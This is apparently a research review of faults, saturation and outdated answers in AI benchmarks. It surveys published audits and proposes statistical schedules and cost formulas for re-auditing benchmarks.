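Auditors rarely choose a benchmark at random. OpenAI looked into SWE-bench Verified because scores had stalled, and Terminal-Bench had drawn dozens of complaints. A benchmark that nobody complains about may have fewer faults, or it may have too few users for anyone to notice them. Companies also have a stake in the results, and less reason to investigate a benchmark they are winning. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, where its rival Anthropic had been ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, according to gentic.news. That doesn't make OpenAI's findings wrong, and its review was serious, with five engineers per task.

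Audits that find no problems are also less likely to become public. Epoch AI started regular benchmark reviews in October 2026, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. The search page for these reviews lists benchmarks that passed as well as flawed ones. If Epoch AI doesn't choose benchmarks based on prior complaints, its reviews could give a fairer picture than the well-known failures do.

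Harbor-Index comes closest to a random sample with a full human review. Its fault rate was at least 44%, counting the 12 confirmed flags and three more faulty tasks that the workflow missed. But its developers had rewritten many of the tasks to fit a shared format, which can introduce new faults, and they were still preparing the collection for release. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how many faults the source benchmarks had when they were first published.

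It is also hard to tell why a later audit finds so much more than the first. Drift is an unlikely explanation for FrontierMath, because the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't change. It also doesn't explain the main faults in SWE-bench Verified, where the unfair tests date from the original fixes. In both cases, the re-audit combined closer scrutiny with better AI. Each SWE-bench Verified task had three reviewers in 2024 and at least six in 2026. The 2026 audit also had 64 attempts by a model that didn't exist during the first review. The 2024 reviewers were already looking for overly specific tests and vague descriptions, so a new definition of a fault doesn't explain what they missed, though the later reviewers may have applied a stricter standard.

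The SWE-Bench Pro audit suggests that people could have found many of these faults without AI. Its engineers judged each task before they read the AI analysis, and they marked more tasks as broken than the agents did. But an AI filter had already chosen the tasks, and reviewers who expect faults may find more.

To separate these causes, researchers could give a random sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified to three groups of engineers who don't know which tasks earlier audits flagged. One group would follow the 2024 procedure, another would have twice as many reviewers per task, and the third would have the original number of reviewers but also see a recent model's attempts. If doubling the reviewers found most of the extra faults, benchmark developers could have caught them before release by paying for more review. If finding them took the model's attempts, even a larger first review would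 have missed them, and the case for auditing again with each generation of models would be much stronger.

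## Surveys of faults and ageing across many benchmarks

Auditors did not pick SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench at random, so those cases can't show how common faults are in other benchmarks. Four surveys cover between five and 168 benchmarks each, selected on other grounds. Between them, they measure faulty tasks, loss of the power to separate leading models, outdated facts and badly written questions. Faulty tasks need repair or removal, while a sound benchmark that the best models have all mastered needs harder questions or retirement. An outdated answer needs replacing, and the new answer may also go out of date.

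### Auto Benchmark Audit

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) use AI agents to audit benchmarks. A collector agent first downloads a benchmark and lists where to find each task's instructions, reference answer and tests. A fresh session of Claude Opus 4.7 then audits each task separately. Following a rubric, it judges whether most of five competent developers, seeing only the instructions, would write a solution that passes the tests. It must cite files to support every finding and suggest a fix. A fault is minor if a competent person could, with deliberate effort, work out what the tests require, and major if no amount of expertise would be enough.

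The researchers selected benchmarks reported in at least two of five recent model releases, as well as those accepted for the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. They usually sampled 200 tasks from each of the larger benchmarks.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks with a major fault | Tasks with only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
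| Medicine | 17 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 37 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All | 168 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

In mathematics and science, about two thirds of the faults were unclear or incomplete instructions. In safety and retrieval, more than half were in the grading, which often relies on another model's judgement. Some faults are plain errors. One question in MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* from the convent of San Marco and asks what kind of building it was made for. The answer key lists "royal palace", although "religious institution" is among the options. Some graders are too lenient. A task in Toolathlon, a benchmark for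 tool-using agents, asks for three researchers who meet certain conditions, but the grader checks for only two names and would accept anybody called Lei Zhang.

The average of 25.7% overstates the problem in a typical benchmark, because about a dozen benchmarks have rates of 80% or more; the median is about 20%. A rate near 100% suggests one fault in a shared prompt or grader, or a mistake in the audit, rather than hundreds of separate errors. If the collector failed to supply the right files, for example, every task would look incomplete. *Auditing the Audit* warns that such silent failures can reverse an audit's conclusion.

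Three of the benchmarks with well-known faults are in the survey, so the same auditor can compare them with the rest.

| Benchmark | Major faults | Major or minor faults | Faults found by dedicated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.2% | 11.4% | 16% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.6% | 27.0% | 31% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 11.6% | 31.1% | 27–34% |
| All 168 | 25.7% | 40.8% | – |

All three benchmarks have fewer faults than average, which is the best available evidence that the famous cases are not unusually bad. They received more review before release than most benchmarks do, and they became famous because many people used them.

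### How far to trust the automated auditor

People checked 56 of the major findings. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%, so the false-alarm rate is between 9% and 27%, depending on how one counts partial agreement. The sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them about medicine or safety, so nobody has checked the auditor's accuracy in the two fields with the highest fault rates.

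The auditor also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had fixed without seeing its results, and 15 of the 24 that experts had corrected in BixBench, a set of computational biology tasks. It found 10 of 12 in ScienceAgentBench, but that was an easier test because it included only faults that an AI auditor can find. According to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), another AI auditor, BenchGuard, had reported all 12, and the benchmark's creators then confirmed them. Nine subject experts had helped to review ScienceAgentBench before release, but the faults had still got through.

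If 73% of the flagged tasks are really faulty and the auditor finds two thirds of all faulty tasks, the false alarms and missed faults nearly cancel, and the true share of tasks with major faults is about 28%. Two thirds may be too high, because the auditor could read recorded attempts by agents on Terminal-Bench but read only the task files for the full survey. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on eight benchmarks. From the files alone, the auditor rated as major only about half of the major faults it found with recorded attempts.

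Removing every flagged task raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 by nearly 10 points. Some systems moved as many as eight places in the SWE-bench Verified ranking, though the top three did not change. Twelve of the 15 systems listed had scored within 2.6 points of each other before the removal, so removing the same number of tasks at random, which the researchers did not test, might also have reordered them.

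### Loss of discrimination in 60 benchmarks

A benchmark can stop separating models without containing a single faulty question. Akhtar and colleagues took the five best scores on each of 60 text benchmarks and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the expected noise. If s₁ and s₅ are those two scores and n is the number of questions, they calculate

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

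and define the saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap widens. They call a benchmark highly saturated at 0.7 or above.

This formula uses √n where an ordinary standard error would use n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results, but size still matters a great deal. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is 0.84 with 400 questions and 0.41 with 10,000.

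The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, but this count depends on using the square root of n in the index. When the researchers used n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their order changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

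In a regression on all the recorded properties, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of questions is partly built in, because the formula for saturation includes it. The effect of age is weak on its own. Saturation affected 43% of benchmarks up to two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

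Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-text answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options, and multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer mainly because they were newer. Private benchmarks were as saturated as public ones, so Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on private test sets, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%, so the study can't rule out a large benefit from keeping tests private. Expert-written questions look more promising, because benchmarks that used them were less saturated than others of similar age.

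Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong labels or contamination, and these 40 were more saturated than the other 20. They were also 21 months older on average, so the faults may not be the cause of the saturation. The index also doesn't show whether models have mastered a benchmark, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models bunched at 60% can produce the same index as five bunched at 95%. A high index is therefore a reason to look for faults before replacing the questions.

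### Outdated answers in five factuality benchmarks

*When Benchmarks Age* measures how often the answer keys of five benchmarks are out of date. A language model picked out the questions whose answers can change, such as which country has the largest population. An automated search then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, and another model compared them with the keys. The key for SelfAware, one of the five, still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

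| Benchmark | Released | Questions whose answer can change | Share of these reported as outdated | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, and its figures are much lower than the headline shares. Even so, 7% of TruthfulQA is more than enough to affect a comparison between models with similar scores.

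The reported shares of outdated answer keys for BoolQ (64%) and Natural Questions (24.2%) are probably wrong. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 78% of the changeable questions, including 17% where that answer contradicted the key. The key was therefore current for the other 61%, so at most 39% of the keys can be outdated. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer against the key 24.1% of the time. If only 24.2% of the keys were outdated, it gave the current answer to almost every question with an outdated key, which is unlikely because it did so for only 37% of questions overall. Both reported shares are identical to the share of current answers that another model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave on the same benchmark, so somebody may have copied the wrong numbers.

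The other three figures are consistent with each other, but they include some search errors. Human reviewers judged the retrieved answer correct in 89.5% of 105 cases, and a wrong search result can make a correct answer key look outdated.

Of the eight models tested, the better-informed ones lost more points for giving up-to-date answers that were marked wrong because the answer keys were outdated. On TruthfulQA, this happened to GPT-4o-mini on 23% of the questions whose answers can change over time, and to Llama-3-8B on 8%. These losses amount to 4.5 and 1.6 points over the whole benchmark. Outdated keys therefore reduced GPT-4o-mini's measured lead over Llama-3-8B by about three points, not counting any points that either model gained by repeating an old answer.

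BoolQ gives the model a passage to read with each question, and the passage may be outdated along with the answer key. A maintainer who updated only the key would then penalise models for relying on the text they were given. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the current answers 2.7 points more often than with the key, but with the passages it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often.

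### Writing flaws in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied standards from education to up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve benchmarks. The toolkit searches the web for exact copies of each question and tests whether models can guess the answer from the options alone. It also uses language models to check each question against 19 rules for writing exam questions, such as keeping the wording clear and making every wrong option plausible. In seven of the twelve benchmarks, more than 90% of the questions seemed to break at least two rules. The figure was 100% for HellaSwag, a commonsense test with machine-written options.

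These figures do not mean that 90% of the questions are invalid, because the rules also discourage things a model can usually cope with, such as "none of the above" and numerical options in the wrong order. False alarms also add up across the 19 rules. If the checker wrongly reported each rule as broken 5% of the time, independently of the others, a flawless question would appear to break two or more about a quarter of the time. The checker's real error rate is not negligible. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, point to its F1 score of 0.66 for a leading model (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of flaws found, and 1 is perfect). Moore also worked on *BenchMarker*, so this criticism comes from inside the project.

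Models averaged about 75% on questions with two or more apparent writing errors and about 83% on the rest. When Balepur and colleagues removed the flawed questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Unlike the Auto Benchmark Audit team, they also removed questions at random for comparison. Gemini then rose to second and Claude fell to third, so about half of each shift did not depend on which questions were flawed. That half probably arose because both kinds of removal gave less weight to benchmarks with very few flawless questions. Removing questions that were online or guessable did not change the order.

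Moore and Diana add that filtering out flawed questions does not show what repairing them would do, since the remaining questions may differ in subject and difficulty. Repairs can also introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by a language model, and the share of questions with more than one apparently correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an atomic number changes. The correct answer is "zero", but one of the added "wrong" options is "does not change". Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite flawed TruthfulQA questions. The share with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions gained a new error. Corrected benchmarks therefore need to be checked again before release.

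### Why one survey cannot give a rate of decay

All four surveys describe benchmarks at one point in time, so differences between old and new benchmarks don't reliably show the effect of age. For example, 37% of TriviaQA's changeable answers were outdated after eight years, or fewer than five points a year, compared with 28% of SelfAware's after two years, or 14 points a year. But SelfAware took many of its questions from older datasets, including TriviaQA, so its release date understates the age of its facts. Some answer keys may also have been wrong from the start, and a single comparison with the current answer can't distinguish those from keys that became wrong later.

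The saturation study has a similar problem, because its older benchmarks came more often from crowdworkers, and their higher saturation may reflect how they were written rather than their age. The researchers also kept only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, and those found through developers' reports had to appear in at least five. Benchmarks that companies abandoned soon after saturation were less likely to qualify, which could make ageing look slower than it is.

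For faulty tasks, a second survey would settle the matter only if it separated changes in the benchmark from changes in the auditor, because a newer model would probably find more faults in the same files. This would require running the old auditor on the current benchmark, and the new auditor on both the current version and the one audited in 2026. Wang and colleagues pinned the versions they audited and published their prompts, so this is possible while Opus 4.7 remains available. Tasks that depend on live services would still need repeated runs because, as Buchanan and colleagues note, their difficulty can change after an audit.

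Researchers could estimate the other two rates from existing records. Old versions of Wikipedia pages would show when many of the outdated answers changed, and dated leaderboard entries would show when the top five scores converged. Akhtar and colleagues call for such leaderboard histories. Until someone assembles them, the surveys can show that faults and outdated answers are common, but not how many months a clean benchmark stays that way.

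## When to re-audit

Nobody has measured how fast a clean benchmark decays, so a maintainer cannot calculate the right interval between audits. They can either audit on fixed dates or audit when something happens that makes faults more likely or more damaging.

### The quarterly recommendation

Truong and colleagues advise adding newly released models to the pool every quarter so that their method provides continuous monitoring. They give this advice in one sentence, and their experiments did not compare different intervals.

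The pace of model releases gives some support to re-auditing every quarter. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. That is about six a quarter, so a quarterly audit will nearly always have new models to add. Enlarging the pool is a much weaker reason, because going from 60 models to 68 lowers the standard error of a correlation near zero only from 0.129 to 0.121. The case for quarterly audits therefore depends on new models being better at exposing faults, which the pool-size experiments could not separate from the effect of having more models.

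Fixed dates also prevent anyone from timing an audit in response to a result, such as a rival taking the lead. But if a much stronger model comes out the week after an audit, auditors won't review its answers for about three months.

### Events that justify an earlier audit

Questions that pass an audit with one model can fail with a newer one. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question, eight times in shuffled order, and removed every item it got right at least five times. Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 20% on the remaining 8,128 items, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 52%.

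Haiku is a small model, so a stronger one might have caught more of these items at the start. Still, the result shows that passing a check with one model is weak evidence of passing with the next. It also suggests that most releases don't need a special audit. Ovcharov tested eighteen other models and corrected for their tendency to favour certain positions. Only four scored well above chance, and the other fourteen were within about three points of it. Newer models also sometimes score worse than older ones. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness, and scores fell in nearly half of the 40 steps from one generation to the next. A new top score is therefore a better reason to re-audit than a new release.

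A score plateau is harder to interpret, because the remaining questions may be faulty or the models may have mastered the sound ones. Burkert and colleagues found that four strong models scored between 4.4 and 4.6 on their five-point translation scale. They tested 133 new sentences and used 22 of them to replace the least informative of their original 100, but the four models' scores still fell within 0.18 points. Reporting only the 50 sentences with the lowest scores widened the spread to 0.26. Selecting items because strong models do badly on them can also raise the share of faulty items, as Guo found with images, so a maintainer should audit such a subset before relying on it.

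Maintainers can find questions to re-audit by looking for those where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that checks factual claims and examines where it disagreed with the labels in three older fact-checking datasets. On ExpertQA, the agent disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Experts re-annotated 30 of those claims without seeing either answer, and sided with the agent on 28. On SciFact, which has better documented labels, the agent disagreed with 29 of 188. In 12 of those cases, the cited abstract did not support the label. Experts could settle ten of the other 17, and sided with the agent on four of those. Disagreement is thus a useful trigger for a re-audit, but the share of disputed labels that are wrong depends on how carefully the dataset was labeled.

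Maintainers need to check routinely for changed facts and broken software, since models' scores may not reveal them. They can rerun the known-correct solutions and attach a review date to each answer that may change. Comparing two versions of the same model item by item also helps. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out that a two-point gain in the total can conceal large changes on individual items. If the newer version fails a task that the older one always solved, the model may have got worse, but the task may also have broken.

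User reports arrive continuously, and a maintainer can confirm most of them one at a time. *GIM* (2026) presents a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning. Its maintainers plan to put confirmed corrections into later releases and to retire a public item when there is credible evidence that models have memorised it, but they don't commit to a fixed timetable. A cluster of similar reports is a reason to audit the whole benchmark, because one fault in a shared grader can affect hundreds of items.

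### A limit on the share of failures due to faults

A maintainer can also set a limit on e/F, the share of a model's failures that come from invalid items. If 5% of the items are invalid and the best model fails 15% of the benchmark, invalid items account for a third of its failures. For a limit L, the maintainer can calculate in advance the score that will trigger a re-audit, which is 1 − e/L.

| Invalid items (*e*) | Score at which faults reach a third of failures | Score at which they reach half |
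|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 98% |
| 2% | 94% | 96% |
| 5% | 85% | 90% |
| 10% | 70% | 80% |

Each successful audit lowers *e* and so raises the score that triggers the next one. The triggers in the table are for a model that fails every invalid item. On GSM8K, models failed only about a fifth of the invalid items. At that rate, the trigger for *e* = 5% would rise from 85% to 97%.

Estimating *e* is difficult. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of nine benchmarks on applying written policies to cases, warns that selected cases cannot establish an error rate for a whole benchmark. Flagged items are selected cases, so the estimate needs a random sample, and a small one leaves a wide margin of error. If experts read 100 random items and find five invalid, the 95% confidence interval for *e* runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. With a failure rate *F* of 15%, the interval for *e/F* would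 run from 11% to 75%.

### How educational testing monitors its questions

Testing agencies reuse questions for years, so they have long had to watch for item parameter drift, a change in a question's difficulty or in how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A question can become easier because it has leaked, or harder because schools have stopped teaching the topic.

In *Quality Control for Scoring Tests Administered in Continuous Mode*, Allalouf, Gutentag and Baumer (2017) give a timetable for tests that small groups take throughout the year. They recommend that the testing agency check the answer keys and each question's statistics every month, and look for drift every three months. The three-month interval matches Truong and colleagues' only by coincidence, because the amounts of data differ so much. Allalouf and colleagues' example is an Israeli placement test with about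 6,000 candidates a year, so each quarterly check covers about 1,500 new sets of answers.

The basic tool is the Shewhart control chart, which plots a result for each period against two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the expected value. On the Israeli test, average scores crossed the limits in a pattern that repeated from year to year. After the analysts adjusted for differences between the candidates, such as where they took the test, the few remaining deviations fell in April and November, when very few people take it.

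A Shewhart chart judges each period separately and can miss a small, lasting change. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations instead:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the deviation in period t, in standard errors, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting shift of one standard error adds 0.5 per period on average and sets off the alarm after about ten periods. A Shewhart chart has a 2.3% chance of catching the same shift in any one period, so it takes about 44 periods on average. *Monitoring Item Performance With CUSUM Statistics in Continuous Testing* (Lee and Lewis, 2021) adapts CUSUM to detect questions that candidates had seen beforehand, using small and varying samples.

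Chen, Lee and Li (2020) explain in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* that the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure to chart because it rises whenever a more able group takes the test. They instead chart the difference between the observed percentage and the one expected from a group of that ability, divided by its standard error. They estimate the group's ability from questions known to be unchanged, such as new ones that nobody has seen.

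Chen and colleagues then calculate the probability that each question has changed. Starting with the least likely to have changed, they keep as many questions as they can while the average probability of those kept stays at or below 1%. An expert reviews the rest. For example, if five questions have probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 30%, the first four stay in use because their average is 0.9%, and the fifth goes to the expert.

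### What carries over to a small pool of related models

The same adjustment for ability applies when comparing generations of models. Each generation answers more questions correctly, so raw success rates would rise on nearly every sound question. A maintainer should check whether new models do worse on a question than their results on the rest of the benchmark predict.

The charts are poorly suited to AI benchmarks. Ten periods is about a month for the Israeli test, which runs about 120 times a year, but two and a half years for a benchmark with quarterly audits. Benchmark samples are also far too small. When about half of the candidates succeed on a question, the standard error of its success rate is about 1 percentage point with 2,000 candidates and 18 points with eight new models. Similarities between the models increase the error further. The charts would clearly show only an almost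 total change, such as when a dead web page makes a task impossible, and rerunning the stored solution would find that sooner.

Old responses can also hide a new fault in a task. An exam has new candidates each session, but most rows of a benchmark's response matrix come from earlier audits. Suppose 42 of 60 old models solved a task, the task then broke, and all eight new models failed it. The success rate across all 68 models would be 62%, down only slightly from 70%, even though the task is now impossible.

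A better approach is to keep a few open-weight models as fixed references and rerun them at each audit. Their weights do not change, so if one repeatedly fails a task it used to solve reliably, the cause must be the task, the grader or the set-up. Auditors also do not have to estimate how capable the new models are.

Testing agencies also use response times to detect drift. Kang's *Detecting item parameter drift online using response and response times* describes a procedure that combines them with the answers. Agent benchmarks could record running time for the same purpose. In Terminal-Bench, agents often worked around a broken software version, so drift might make runs longer before it makes them fail.

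### False flags accumulate

If a statistical rule wrongly flags 1% of sound items, it will wrongly flag about ten items at every audit of a benchmark with 1,000 sound items. Four audits with completely new answers would wrongly flag about 39 different items in total, and twelve would wrongly flag about 114.

Early audits remove the faults that are easiest to find, so false flags make up a growing share of what later audits flag. If one audit flags 30 faulty questions and 10 sound ones, and the next flags 10 of each, the share of correct flags falls from 75% to 50%, even though the method works as well as before. Reviewers who see this decline may conclude too early that the benchmark is clean or that the statistics used to flag questions are useless.

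One remedy is to review an item only if two audits in a row flag it, but this helps less when the audits share most of their data, as successive audits do. If 60 of the 68 models in the second audit were also in the first, and the models err independently, the two results for a sound item have a correlation of about 0.94. Roughly six of the ten false flags would then recur, compared with 0.1 on average if the audits were independent. A repeated flag is convincing only if the new models' answers also support it, and eight new models are too few to show that. A maintainer could wait for a year's worth of new models, or require a different kind of evidence, such as strong models agreeing on another answer.

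Keeping a record of cleared items works better. Once a reviewer has found an item sound, it should return to the list only if there is new evidence, such as a stronger model's answer that conflicts with the key or a user complaint. The record also protects against changes unrelated to the item. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) replayed 141 updates of GIFT-Eval, a leaderboard that orders forecasting models by their average rank. In 14 updates, adding new models reversed the order of top-ten models that nobody had rerun. Correlation statistics also depend on which models are in the pool, so an item can be flagged merely because the pool has changed.

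A fixed review budget, such as the 50 most suspect items each quarter, limits the work but not the number of changed items that go unread. Chen and colleagues' rule instead limits the share of changed questions among those still in use, so it can require a lot of reading. In simulations with a pool of 500 questions and weak signs of change, the rule flagged about ten questions per session, and about 80% of those had not changed. With 1,001 to 3,000 test takers per session and clearer signs, it typically flagged fewer than three, nearly all correctly. The improvement was smaller when the rule accounted for uncertainty about how often questions leak and how far the leaks spread. A maintainer with a small pool is much closer to the weak-signal case, so a fixed budget is more practical.

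Hidden test items show whether reviewers are reliable. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims had known answers, but the specialists could not tell which ones. On their own, they got 60.8% of these right. After four rounds of judging evidence from increasingly capable AI agents, they got 90.9% right. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same claims repeatedly.

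A reviewer's score also depends on the mix of hidden items. Huang and colleagues used four unsupported claims for every supported one, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 80%. Benchmark maintainers should therefore report both the share of planted faults that reviewers catch and the share of sound items they wrongly reject. Small hidden sets give only rough estimates of these rates. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

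### Choosing and keeping models

The models most worth adding are new top performers and models from developers with few models in the pool. Burkert and colleagues add models throughout the year, but only general-purpose ones, excluding those built mainly for coding or agent work. This suits an audit of general questions, since a specialized model's uneven skills can make a sound question look suspect. A benchmark of coding tasks would need the coding models.

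Maintainers should check each new model's row of results before using it. *Mizan* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, describes two published runs that scored near zero on one part of the test because of an infrastructure failure. The maintainers withdrew both runs and retested the models. In an audit, such a row makes every item in the failed part look harder. Because those items all fail together, it also raises the correlations between them and can hide a faulty one. *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests whether models let knowledge of later events influence decisions set in the past, requires a short trial run of any new model, inspected by hand, before the full run.

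Old, weak models are usually worth keeping for the correlation statistics because their answers are already stored, but they don't help in counting how many strong models give an answer different from the key. A model can be removed once it scores no better than guessing, because its passes are then random. Burkert and colleagues never remove a model, but by default their leaderboard shows only those released in the past 12 months. An audit can likewise keep a model's answers without including them in its counts.

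A few developers can dominate a pool even when many take part. Their pool includes 13 developers, more than the ten that Truong and colleagues recommend, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supplied 30 of the 53 models. A common measure of concentration divides the square of the total number of models by the sum of the squares of each developer's count. It gives 7.3 for this pool, which is about as concentrated as if seven developers had supplied equal numbers of models. Allowing at most five models per developer would raise the figure to ten but leave only 38 models.

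Giving models from large families less weight would reduce the imbalance without discarding any of them. The auditor should also remove near-duplicates, as Land and Bikel did, and take the same care with different reasoning settings of one model. Burkert and colleagues tested 82 configurations of their 53 models, and counting these as 82 separate models would make the pool look more varied than it is.

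### MLCommons and DeepFact

In April 2026 MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that publishes benchmarks, described a Continuous Prompt Stewardship System for its safety benchmark, AILuminate. The first version of AILuminate has 24,000 human-written prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons keeps these prompts private and holds others in reserve. Under the new system, it measures each prompt to decide when to replace it. Signs that a prompt needs replacing include a decline in how well it separates models, scores near the maximum, and growing correlation with other prompts.

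Whenever prompts are added or removed, the system recalculates the balance of hazards, difficulty and language. Any gaps determine which new prompts to write. When the grading model's judgment is uncertain, a qualified person reviews the case, and MLCommons plans to report how much of the prompt set people have reviewed. MLCommons was still building the first working parts of the system during 2026, and its announcement gives no numerical thresholds.

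These measurements detect stale prompts better than faulty ones. A prompt that every model handles safely no longer distinguishes between models, but it may still be sound. Removing it would also remove a check for regressions, which *The Moving Target* found to be common between model generations. Maintainers could reasonably move such prompts to a small set that they run occasionally.

DeepFact re-audits its benchmark when a new checking agent disagrees with a verdict. The benchmark consists of claims from research reports, each with a verdict and a written reason. The agent has to submit evidence against the verdict it disputes, and an auditor, either a human expert or a trusted agent, compares the two arguments. Accepted changes create a new version of the benchmark, and the maintainers score the new agent only after that.

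This procedure is biased towards the new agent. Each accepted change moves a verdict to the agent's answer and so gives it a point, while nobody reviews the wrong verdicts that the agent shares. Over many rounds, the benchmark could drift towards the opinions of the agents that challenge it. Also auditing a random sample of the verdicts the agent agrees with would reveal this.

Huang and colleagues monitor accuracy on the hidden items and bring in people to recalibrate the benchmark once changes made by agents exceed a small share of the verdicts. They suggest a threshold of about 5%, or about 31 of the 621 claims in the test set. They also suggest ending revisions when the audit budget runs out, accuracy on the hidden items settles above a target, or a preset maintenance period ends. Settled accuracy is a good reason to stop correcting old verdicts, but the benchmark still needs checking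 for facts that have changed.

### An illustrative year

The following example uses invented figures to show how a re-audit schedule might work. A benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them invalid. Its maintainer starts in January with answers from 60 models and adds answers from eight more each quarter, at most two from any one developer.

Every month, a program reruns the known-correct solutions and lists the answers due for review, and the maintainer reads users' reports. Every quarter, the maintainer runs the new models on a short trial and then on the full benchmark, reruns three reference models, and recalculates the statistics. The maintainer then sends the most suspect items to experts, mixed with 20 unmarked items whose status is already known. The maintainer adds confirmed corrections to a working copy immediately and to a public version in December. If a model sets a new top score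 between audits, the maintainer briefly checks the questions on which the strongest models give the same answer but the answer key differs.

The January audit catches 60% of the invalid items. Later audits catch 40% of those that remain, because the ones that were easy to catch are gone. Another five items become invalid each quarter. The rule wrongly flags 1% of sound items, but reviewers skip any they have already cleared, so each later audit adds only about four new false flags. To calculate the share of failures due to faulty items, we assume that the best model fails every invalid item.

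| Audit | Models | Sound items the best model solves | Invalid items before the audit | Share of its failures due to faults | Invalid items found | New false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 90% | 50 | 34% | 30 | 10 |
| April | 68 | 92% | 25 | 24% | 10 | 4 |
| July | 76 | 94% | 20 | 25% | 8 | 4 |
| October | 84 | 97% | 17 | 37% | 7 | 4 |

Over the year, experts read 77 flagged items and confirm 55 as invalid, leaving ten invalid items undetected. Without a record of cleared items, they would have read about 95 to find the same 55. Although only a third as many invalid items are left in October as in January, they cause a larger share of the best model's failures, because the model now makes so few mistakes of its own.

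If the maintainer had audited only when faults made up at least a third of the best model's failures, they would have skipped the April audit. The uncorrected faults would then have raised that share to 34% by July, triggering an audit, and another would have followed in October. For a benchmark this close to its maximum score, auditing by the calendar and auditing at this threshold therefore produce almost the same schedule.

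On a harder benchmark, where the best model solves 60% of the sound items all year, the same 50 faulty items would cause only 12% of its failures in January. With no audits and five more faulty items each quarter, that share would rise to about 15% in October. One full audit a year would be enough for such a benchmark, provided that the monthly checks continued and no plateau or cluster of complaints gave a reason to audit sooner.

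## What regular multi-model audits cost

The costs of an audit are running the models, paying experts to read the flagged items, repairing the faulty ones, and updating the scores. For short questions, nearly all the money goes to the experts. For agent tasks, running the models can cost more, especially if the maintainer reruns old models instead of keeping their results.

### A formula for each cost

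Suppose that a benchmark has N items, that each model attempts every item T times, and that one attempt costs c. Running m new models then costs

m × N × T × c

An audit that runs all M models in the pool takes M/m times as many model runs as one that runs only the m new models. With 62 stored models and eight new ones, that is almost nine times as many. The gap widens because each audit enlarges the pool. Over four quarterly audits with eight new models each, a maintainer who runs only the new models makes 32 runs, while one who runs the whole pool each time makes 70 + 78 + 86 + 94 = 328.

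Expert review costs

K × r × h × w

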